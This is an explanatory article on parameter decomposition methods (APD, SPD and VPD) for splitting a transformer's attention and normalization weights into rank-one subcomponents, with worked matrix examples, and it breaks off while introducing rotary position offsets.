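# Decomposing transformer attention weights and normalization into parameter components

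## What does it mean to split a transformer's weights into components?

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that rewrite a trained network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, in the hope that each piece carries out one recognisable part of what the network does. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer networks into algorithms people can follow. A language model already has visible parts, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that these often don't match single computations. For example, one computation can stretch across several heads.

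Largely the same group of researchers developed three successive methods: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in 2025, and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in 2026. They tried the first two mainly on toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The 2026 paper applied VPD to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Attention is the awkward part of a transformer to decompose because of the arithmetic within a single layer.

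### One transformer layer

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and in the four-layer model it has 768 entries per token.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them) works on each token separately. With $x_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$, the layer computes

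$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))_t, \qquad x'_t = \tilde{x}_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_t)).$$

Norm stands for normalization, which divides a token's vector by a measure of its own size before a block receives it. The four-layer model has the variant RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

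Here $d$ is the number of entries, $g_i$ is the learned scale for entry $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every $g_i$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), because the normalization keeps a vector's direction but discards its length. LayerNorm, the other common variant, subtracts the average of the entries first.

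The attention block has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. The model divides them among several attention heads that run side by side, six of them in the four-layer model, each with 128 dimensions of its own. With $n_t$ for the normalized vector at token $t$, head $h$ computes a query, a key and a value for each token:

$$q^h_t = W^h_Q n_t, \qquad k^h_s = W^h_K n_s, \qquad v^h_s = W^h_V n_s$$

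The dot product of the query at token $t$ with the key at an earlier token $s$ (or at $t$ itself), divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is the attention score. Softmax then turns the scores for token $t$ into positive proportions that add up to 1:

$$z^h_{t,s} = \frac{q^h_t \cdot k^h_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a^h_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(z^h_{t,s})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(z^h_{t,s'})}$$

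Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become proportions of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These proportions are the attention pattern. The head sums the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by its own share of the output matrix, and the block adds up the results of all heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(n)_t = \sum_h W^h_O \sum_{s \le t} a^h_{t,s} \, v^h_s$$

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes word order by rotating each query and key, two entries at a time, by angles proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the offset, the distance in tokens between the query and the key.

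Textbook presentations usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. The per-head form gives the same numbers, and McCormick, in *Reframing Attention*, prefers it because it makes two separate processes visible. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves from there. Without RoPE, the attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product $(W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K$. Researchers call this product the head's QK circuit and the product $W^h_O W^h_V$ its OV circuit.

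### Rank-one pieces of a matrix

The pieces into which SPD and VPD split a weight matrix are outer products. The outer product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. For $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$,

$$u v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying an input $x$ by this matrix takes the dot product of $x$ with $v$, which is a single number, and scales $u$ by that number. Every output is therefore a multiple of $u$. The input (1, 0) gives the number 3 and the output (3, 6). The input (1, −3) gives the number 0, so the output is the zero vector.

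A matrix of this form has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. In the four-layer model, a head's QK circuit is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 128 because the head's query and key vectors have 128 dimensions.

In parameter decomposition, a subcomponent is a rank-one piece of one weight matrix. It responds to the input along its read vector $V$ and produces output along its write vector $U$. Its activation is the dot product of the input with $V$, which some authors also multiply by the length of $U$.

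The difficulty is that a matrix does not come with a preferred set of pieces. Here is one small matrix of rank two and three ways to write it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$= \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

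$$= \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every matrix on the right has rank one, and there are infinitely many other splits. Algebra alone gives no reason to pick one, but the inputs can. If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split in the first line is simpler to use because only one piece contributes to the output for each input. The same is true of the split in the second line if every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1).

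The second line is also the matrix's singular value decomposition, a standard method that always chooses perpendicular read vectors and perpendicular write vectors. Researchers had previously applied it to network weights and found interpretable structure. But it can never return more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and networks seem to fit more computations into a layer than the layer has dimensions by letting them share overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore allows more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, as in the third line of the example.

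### What a good decomposition should achieve

Weights can be split in many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing a split. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes three. The components should sum to the weights of the original network (faithfulness). The network should need as few of them as possible to reproduce its output on any given input (minimality). Each component should use as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers (simplicity).

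Without any one of these requirements, a useless decomposition could meet the rest. Treating the whole network as a single component gives the correct sum and uses only one component for every input, but it teaches us nothing. A list of all the neurons is also perfectly accurate, and each item is simple, but Braun and colleagues reject it because it is needlessly long and many neurons have several unrelated functions.

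The network does not need a component on some input if removing it (ablation) leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights behind that fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the answer on a prompt that calls for the fact, while deleting that direction should make no difference on other prompts. A rank-one piece of one matrix could hold only part of such a mechanism, so "component" refers to a group of subcomponents, possibly from several matrices, that do one job together.

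These requirements still leave a loophole, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe. A decomposition could invent a low-rank component for each training input that produces the right output on that input alone, then add one more component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes. To rule this out, they also require that the components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails this test because leaving some of the invented components on would spoil the output on other inputs.

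It is an open question whether a real language model contains mechanisms that meet these criteria, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their results are somewhat encouraging. They split the four-layer model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and a single token needed 205 on average. However, keeping only the subcomponents with a nonzero predicted importance at each token raised the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation.

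Most earlier work decomposes activations, the vectors that a network computes on its way to an output. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder learns to predict a block's output from its input through a wide layer of rarely active units. Bushnaq and colleagues credit these methods with much of what is known about the internal representations of language models. But they object that activations are the results of a computation, and that a transcoder replaces the original machinery with functions of a different form. The mismatch is especially plain for attention, because Braun and colleagues doubt that any finite dictionary can closely imitate softmax. A subset of weight components is itself a set of weights, so it can run in the original architecture, softmax included. These comparisons come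 from the people who invented parameter decomposition. Also, a piece isn't necessarily meaningful because it runs in the original architecture, as the lookup table shows.

### Adding weights and adding effects

It is easy to slide from "the weights are a sum of pieces" to "the output is a sum of what the pieces do". The statement about weights is true of every decomposition. If a method finds $C$ subcomponents for a matrix $W$, then

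$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. With $\Delta$ included, the sum is exact by definition. Training keeps $\Delta$ small, and in the four-layer model leaving it out while keeping every subcomponent raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

The components' effects also add together as far as the output of that one matrix. Matrix multiplication is linear, so $Wx$ equals $\sum_c U_c (V_c \cdot x)$ plus the small contribution of $\Delta$. Removing a component subtracts only its own term from this sum.

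The effect of a piece is the change in the network's final output when one removes only that piece. These effects, however, do not add up, so one cannot predict the effect of removing several pieces by measuring each alone and summing the results. Two pieces that seem harmless to remove individually may matter a great deal together. In an attention layer, additivity fails in three places.

**The query-key product.** An attention score multiplies a query by a key, each computed from its own weights, so the effects of removing a query piece and a key piece don't simply add. Suppose the input is 1, the query weight is 3, split into pieces 2 and 1, and the key weight is 4, split into pieces 3 and 1. The score is 12. Removing the smaller query piece lowers it by 4 and removing the smaller key piece lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 6, not 7. Removing each of the four pieces alone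 lowers the score by 8, 4, 9 and 3. These effects total 24, twice the score, because each contribution to the score needs one query piece and one key piece and is counted once for each. The same double counting can arise between pieces of the value and output matrices, which also multiply each other.

Because attention scores pass through a softmax, the effect of removing one pair of subcomponents depends on which other pairs remain. Suppose a token can attend to two positions, and two subcomponent pairs each add 2 to the first position's score, while the second position scores 0. With both pairs in place, the first position receives 98 per cent of the attention. Removing one pair lowers that by 10 points, to 88 per cent, while removing both lowers it by 48 points, to 50 per cent. Softmax also has no natural "off" state. Christensen and Smith note that if a decomposition marks none of a head's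 query or key subcomponents as active, all of the scores are zero, so the head attends evenly to every position available to it and still moves information. For this reason they decline to compare the size of their decompositions with the results of pruning, which deletes parts of a network.

**Normalization.** Removing a subcomponent in an early layer can change entries of the normalized residual stream that it never wrote to, because the next normalization divides the whole vector by its size. For example, suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and one subcomponent wrote the 4. RMSNorm turns this vector into about (0.85, 1.13). Without the subcomponent, the vector is (3, 0), which RMSNorm turns into about (1.41, 0), so the first entry is two thirds larger. Bushnaq and colleagues worry less about this than about the richer nonlinear behaviour of attention heads and MLP neurons. They describe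 normalization as "not very functionally expressive" and hope its role will be easy to understand, but they did not measure this.

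## How are the components found?

All three methods train a separate set of numbers that hold the components, while the network under study, called the target model, stays fixed. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimize a weighted sum of penalties, called losses, each of which represents one criterion for a good decomposition. The methods differ mainly in how they determine whether the network needs a component on a given input. APD estimates this from gradients, SPD removes components at random and measures the effect on the output, and VPD searches for the removals that damage the output most.

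### APD: importance from gradients

APD treats all the weights of the target model as one vector $\theta^*$. Each component $P_c$ is a vector of the same length, so it can have nonzero entries in every matrix of the network. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components.

For each input, APD then scores the components. An exact score would take one run of the network for every possible combination of removals, which Braun and colleagues ruled out as too expensive. They used gradients instead. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes when that weight changes slightly. For each output $f_o$, APD multiplies the gradient for every weight by the component's share of that weight and adds up the products. With $\nabla f_o$ for the list of all these gradients, the sum is a dot product:

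$$E_{c,o}(x) = \nabla f_o(x) \cdot P_c$$

It estimates how far output $o$ would move without the component. The score, or attribution, of component $c$ on input $x$ combines the estimates for all $d_L$ outputs of the network into one number that cannot be negative:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{E_{c,1}(x)^2 + \dots + E_{c,d_L}(x)^2}{d_L}}$$

This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the weights, which is not true of attention. In the earlier example, the query weight is 3, the key weight is 4, the input is 1 and the score is 12. The gradient of the score is 4 for the query weight and 3 for the key weight. A component that holds 1 of each weight gets an attribution of 4 + 3 = 7, but removing it lowers the score by only 6. Gradients can also miss an effect almost entirely when softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already receives nearly all the attention.

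After scoring, APD adds up the $k$ highest-scoring components and runs the network with only those weights. The minimality loss measures how far this output is from the original network's output. Braun and colleagues fixed the total number of active components across each batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more than others. In some experiments they also required the network's intermediate activations to match, because the components might otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

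APD's simplicity loss penalizes the singular values of each active component's matrices, raised to a power between 0 and 1. This pushes small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank as intended. The loss doesn't penalize rank directly because rank changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

The method worked on toy networks, but it scales badly. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The 24 decomposed matrices of the four-layer language model contain about 28 million weights, so storing 38,912 full-size components would take about 1.1 trillion numbers. Computing the attributions also requires one backward pass per output, and this model has 50,277 outputs, one for each entry in its vocabulary.

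APD is also sensitive to its settings. The user must choose $k$ in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses on an input. Braun and colleagues report that APD often needed extensive tuning before it found the right answer. This is a serious weakness because APD is meant for networks where the right answer is unknown.

### Why every combination must be removable

APD's minimality loss checks a single case, in which all the inactive components are gone at once. A lookup table like the one described earlier can pass this check. Suppose the target is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and the training data contain only the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One can give each input a component of its own and add a fourth component to correct the sum:

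$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{C} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{D}$$

$A$ alone returns (1, 0) correctly, $B$ alone returns (0, 1), and $C$ alone returns (1, 1). Each input needs one component, for a total of three. Splitting into just $A$ and $B$ is more sensible, but (1, 1) then needs both, for a total of four. A method that only counts active components would therefore select the lookup table of $A$, $B$ and $C$.

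The components in the table can give the wrong output when only some of the supposedly inactive ones stay on. With $A$ and $C$ both present, the input (1, 0) comes out as (1.5, 0.5). Adding $D$ corrects the output, because $C$ and $D$ cancel, so $C$ and $D$ can be removed together but not separately. Bushnaq and colleagues require every subset of components that includes the important ones to give the right output, which makes both members of such a pair important. Under this rule, the important components in the table are $A$, $C$ and $D$ on the input (1, 0), $B$, $C$ and $D$ on (0, 1), and all four on (1, 1). The table's total rises to ten, while the total for the sensible split stays at four.

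Braun and colleagues had described a version of the table in which every component is an expert network for one task, except for a last component that makes them all sum to the original network's parameters. They also stated the stricter rule, which allows components to be partially removed. But they considered it intractable to check directly, so APD used its attributions as an approximation. After training, they tested random combinations of removals on one of their toy networks.

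The rule has a practical use as well. Researchers explain a language model a little at a time, perhaps beginning with how it closes brackets and moving on to how it chooses pronouns. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on another input. If every unimportant component is removable in any combination, then

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big),$$

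where $\theta_i$ is a component and the bar separates the input from the weights in use. Combining the two explanations then leaves the first one intact. In the lookup table, combining the explanations of (1, 0) and (1, 1) means using $A$ and $C$, which gives the wrong output on both inputs.

### SPD: removing pieces at random

SPD builds these removals into training and solves the memory problem by working with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. A subcomponent of a 768 by 768 matrix needs only a read vector and a write vector, or 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. All 38,912 subcomponents of the four-layer model take about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the weights they decompose.

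In place of attributions, SPD trains an additional network to predict the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent on each input. (This $g$ has nothing to do with the learned scales $g_i$ in normalization.) A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay as it is, and 0 means that one can remove any amount of it. The prediction sets the range of the subcomponent's mask:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

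The number $r$ is called the source. If $g$ is 0.3, the mask can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1, and a source of 0.5 gives a mask of 0.65. If $g$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever the source. SPD draws every source uniformly at random, which amounts to drawing the mask uniformly between $g$ and 1. It then runs the network with the masked matrices

$$W' = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\, U_c V_c^\top$$

and compares the output with the original.

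Two losses have opposite effects on the predicted importances $g$. The reconstruction loss grows when random masks spoil the output, so it raises $g$ for subcomponents that matter. The minimality loss sums $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents, with a positive power $p$, so it favors lower values of $g$ throughout. Without it, the importance network could predict 1 everywhere and never remove anything. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough, since later steps use other combinations. They added a second reconstruction loss that masks one layer at a time, because masking everything at once made training noisy. The fourth loss is APD's faithfulness loss. The method does not require choosing the number of active subcomponents in advance.

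They tried SPD on toy networks for which they knew, or thought they knew, the true mechanisms:

- **Superposition.** These networks squeeze 5 features through 2 dimensions, or 40 features through 10. SPD found one subcomponent per feature. Their directions matched the true weights to three decimal places and their lengths were within about 1 per cent, whereas APD's components had come out about 10 per cent too short.
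- **Superposition with an identity matrix in the middle.** For the smaller version, SPD found the five feature subcomponents and two more that add up to the 2 by 2 identity matrix. It did not invent a separate piece for each kind of input, even though it had 20 subcomponents available. APD failed on this network.
- **Compressed computation.** Here 50 neurons compute functions of 100 inputs. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input.
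- **Computation spread over layers.** SPD recovered mechanisms that stretched across two and three MLP blocks. APD had managed two but struggled beyond that.

The second matrix in the compressed computation network carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD split this matrix into about 100 parts. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on nearly every input, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD's answer and attribute APD's to a poor choice of $k$. They may well be right, but the researchers had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this matrix was not an independent test of SPD.

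SPD is sensitive to its settings too. When its minimality loss had too much weight, it also split this matrix into roughly one piece per input. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of that splitting to an implementation detail that let masks fall slightly below zero. None of these toy networks contained attention, so these experiments did not test the method on softmax.

### VPD: searching for the worst removal

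Random masks measure average damage well but are poor at finding the worst case. Suppose that 20 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and that ten of them each push an output up by 1 while the other ten each push it down by 1. With all of them present, the pushes cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by a little over 1. Removing exactly the ten that push down would raise it by 10, but random masks will almost never come close to that.

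This problem occurred in language models. After training with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for permitted masks that increased the error and found some that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore includes the search in training. An optimizer computes how the output error changes with each source $r$, moves the sources in the direction that increases the error, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. The mask formula stays the same, so the optimizer can't change the masks of subcomponents with an importance of 1. Gradient descent then changes the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the error these masks cause.

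A thorough search from scratch at every training step would take too much computation, so VPD keeps the sources from one batch of text to the next and improves them three times per batch. A training batch has 64 sequences of 512 tokens, and each subcomponent has its own source at every position of every sequence slot, about 1.3 billion sources in all. Bushnaq and colleagues call the sources persistent because they stay in their slots when new text arrives.

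This search could be made too strong. Theories of superposition predict that circuits the network isn't using still leave a little interference, which is harmless because its positive and negative parts mostly cancel, like the pushes in the example. An optimizer that could choose masks separately for each input could always remove the parts with one sign and keep the rest. Decompositions that Bushnaq and colleagues consider good would then fail the test.

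They want to catch systematic faults, where one choice of masks does damage on many inputs. In their example, someone erases part of a model's knowledge of biology by masking the relevant subcomponents. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects. A systematic fault could spoil its output on thousands of unrelated sentences, while a mask that happens to match the interference on one such sentence would spoil only the output for that sentence.

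Their remedy is to make the optimizer use the same sources for every sequence in a batch. Interference differs between inputs, so shared sources can't be tuned to all of it. VPD applies this rule in full only when it evaluates a finished decomposition, starting with new sources for each batch and taking more search steps than in training. During training, sequences don't share sources, but persistence has a similar effect because much of a source's value comes from earlier text, and three updates can do little to fit it to the current sequence.

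Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the persistent version is a shortcut. The sources could get stuck on a mediocre attack, which would make the training loss look better than it should. To guard against this, they evaluate with new sources. The finished decomposition withstands a short search for attacks reasonably well but fails under a long one, and they don't know for certain how much resistance is enough.

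Unlike SPD, VPD also keeps the remainder $\Delta$ that makes the sum of the pieces exact. It fixes the importance of $\Delta$ at 0, which lets both random and adversarial masks remove any part of it. If $\Delta$ contains an important computation, removing it should spoil the output. Because $\Delta$ can have any rank, it could contain something complicated, so VPD adds a separate loss to keep its entries small.

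### When one piece does two jobs

SPD assumed that a rank-one piece was automatically simple. But two unrelated mechanisms can share a write vector, and then their sum still has rank one:

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top$$

The same happens if they share a read vector. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

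The minimality loss does not favor separating two mechanisms that never occur on the same token. A merged piece is important on exactly those tokens where one of the separate pieces would be, so a merged piece important on 1,000 tokens adds as much to the loss as two pieces important on 500 tokens each.

VPD's frequency penalty makes the merged piece more expensive. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over all tokens in a batch, so that $s_c$ roughly counts the tokens where $c$ matters. The penalty, averaged over the tokens in the batch, is proportional to

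$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

Before averaging, the penalty is now about 9,967 for the merged piece and about 8,969 for the two separate pieces, so splitting lowers it by only 10 per cent. Splitting a single mechanism into two halves that the network always needs together would double the penalty, because both halves would be important on all 1,000 tokens.

The logarithm has a theoretical argument behind it. An error in a frequently used subcomponent does damage on more tokens, so that subcomponent must be described more accurately, and the number of binary digits needed grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses it. Bushnaq and colleagues say, though, that they chose the formula largely by trial and error. Mechanisms that are active almost all the time should be the hardest to separate, since they nearly always occur together. In theory, VPD should separate two circuits that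 are both active on a large share of tokens, because doing so would lower the training loss. Whether it can do so in practice is still an open question in the discussion under Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong.

Rank one can also be too restrictive. If the true mechanism has rank two, VPD masks its two rank-one parts independently, which makes the test stricter than necessary because the network only has to work without the whole mechanism. VPD groups subcomponents into larger components only after training, too late to affect the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes much harm. They rarely used the groups in their own analysis because most subcomponents made sense individually.

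### The five losses together

VPD minimizes a weighted sum of five losses. Both reconstruction losses measure output error with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Loss | What it penalizes | What it enforces | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output error under the worst masks found | Unimportant pieces are removable in any combination | 0.5 |
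| Stochastic reconstruction | Output error under random masks | The same, for typical combinations | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of $\lvert g\rvert^p$ | Few important subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Importance on many tokens | Separate mechanisms stay in separate pieces | 0.0001 |
| Size of Δ | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

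The losses have very different scales, so their coefficients don't show their relative importance. The coefficient for $\Delta$ is very large because the average squared entry of $\Delta$ was only 0.0000024 at the end of training. Random masks, used alongside the adversarial ones, keep training from stalling early on and from focusing on the worst cases while neglecting ordinary ones. For both reconstruction losses, VPD masks a random subset of the 24 matrices at each step, sometimes just one and sometimes all of them. This replaces SPD's compute-intensive layer-by-layer loss.

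The power $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At a power of 2, an importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01. At 0.4 it adds about 0.40, so the loss is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. Training begins with the high power because it is much easier to optimize.

The method still requires tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the coefficient for importance minimality as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The learning rates of the main and adversarial optimizers also need careful tuning. The number of subcomponents matters less, provided it is large enough, because surplus ones go unused. This is an improvement over guessing $k$, but the level of detail in a decomposition still depends partly on the researcher's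 choices.

### What the masks leave alone

SPD and VPD mask only weight matrices. A masked run still computes softmax and normalization exactly, using the attention scores and residual stream that result from the masking. If the masks remove the smaller query piece and the smaller key piece in the earlier example, the score drops by 6, rather than the 7 estimated from the gradients.

APD calculates a linear estimate of what a removal would do. Its successors carry out the removal and test the result, which is the basic way around the fact that effects in attention don't add up. Such a test covers only the masks tried, and it doesn't show how much each subcomponent contributed to an unchanged output or which of them interacted. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to trace influence from one subcomponent to another, with the same weakness under saturated softmax.

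Some parameters never receive a mask. APD and SPD treat all of a network's biases (constants that it adds after a matrix multiplication) as one component that is always active. In each layer of the language model, VPD decomposes the query, key, value and output matrices and the two MLP matrices. It omits the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vectors into predictions. These two matrices share the same weights, which make up about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so the decomposition covers well under half of the total.

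The learned scales of RMSNorm are not among the 24 matrices either, and they apparently keep their original values in every masked run. Each normalization has only 768 of them, but they rescale every entry of the vector before the query, key and value matrices are applied to it.

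## How do components combine inside an attention head?

In an attention head, multiplying out the sums of subcomponents partly shows which subcomponents interact, which masked runs don't show. Each attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. The information the head moves between tokens is a similar sum over value and output subcomponents.

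### Attention scores as sums of pairs

The query matrix of a layer serves all of its heads at once. In the four-layer model, a query subcomponent therefore has one read vector, common to all six heads, and a write vector made up of six slices. Key subcomponents have the same form. With $U^h_{Q,c}$ for the slice of a query write vector in head $h$, and leaving out the small remainder $\Delta$,

$$W^h_Q = \sum_c U^h_{Q,c}\, V_{Q,c}^\top, \qquad W^h_K = \sum_{c'} U^h_{K,c'}\, V_{K,c'}^\top$$

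Bushnaq and colleagues substitute the two sums into the head's QK circuit, at first without RoPE. Transposing an outer product swaps its two vectors, so the write vectors end up next to each other in the middle:

$$(W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K = \Big(\sum_c V_{Q,c}\, (U^h_{Q,c})^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c'} U^h_{K,c'}\, V_{K,c'}^\top\Big) = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U^h_{Q,c} \cdot U^h_{K,c'}\big)\, V_{K,c'}^\top$$

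The expression in brackets is the dot product of two write vectors, a single number. It is the pair's coefficient in head $h$. Each term is an outer product of two read vectors multiplied by this coefficient, so the QK circuit is itself a sum of rank-one pieces. Multiplying by the normalized vectors $n_t$ and $n_s$ of the two tokens gives the attention score:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; z^h_{t,s} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot n_t)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c} \cdot U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot n_s)$$

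A pair contributes only if all three factors are nonzero. The token at $t$ must activate the query subcomponent, the token at $s$ must activate the key subcomponent, and the two subcomponents' write vectors must not be perpendicular in that head.

These contributions add up exactly to the score, unlike the effects of removing single pieces. In the earlier example, with query pieces of 2 and 1 and key pieces of 3 and 1, the effects of removing each piece alone added up to 24, twice the score of 12. The four pairs contribute 6, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 12.

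The number of query-key pairs grows quickly with the number of subcomponents. In the second layer of the four-layer model, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents ended up in use, which gives 720 pairs in each head.

The sum may also need terms from $\Delta$ and from biases to be complete. Each matrix's $\Delta$ forms products with the other matrix's subcomponents and $\Delta$. Some models, including GPT-2, add biases to queries and keys, and each bias acts like a subcomponent whose activation is always 1. Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that the key bias has no effect in a model without RoPE. It shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The query bias does have an effect, because its contribution depends on the token that the head might attend to.

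### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two entries and a single head with two dimensions. The query matrix and the key matrix each have two subcomponents:

| Subcomponent | Read vector $V$ | Write vector $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Query 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Key 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Key 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Adding up the outer products gives the two matrices and their product:

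$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The dot products of the write vectors are 2 for query 1 with key 1, 0 for query 1 with key 2, 1 for query 2 with key 1, and 2 for query 2 with key 2. The expansion of the product therefore has three nonzero terms:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

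If the querying token has the vector (1, 2) and an earlier token has the vector (3, −1), the query subcomponents have activations of 1 and 2, and the key subcomponents have activations of 2 and −1. Before the constant division by $\sqrt{2}$, query 1 with key 1 contributes 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, query 2 with key 1 contributes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, and query 2 with key 2 contributes 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4, for a total score of 4. Query 2 and key 2 lower the score here despite their positive coefficient because the activation of key 2 is negative.

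### How word order enters the coefficient

With RoPE, the score also depends on the offset $\tau = t - s$. If $R_\tau$ is the rotation of the key relative to the query at that offset, the QK circuit becomes $(W^h_Q)^\top R_\tau W^h_K$, and the same substitution gives

$$(W^h_Q)^\top R_\tau W^h_K = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\Big((U^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\, U^h_{K,c'}\Big)\, V_{K,c'}^\top$$

The read vectors are the same as before, but every pair now has a separate coefficient for each offset.

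In the example, suppose that RoPE turns vectors by 90 degrees per token. At an offset of 1 it turns the key by 90 degrees clockwise relative to the query, so the write vector of key 1 changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and that of key 2 from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The same two token vectors now get very different scores depending on how far apart they are:

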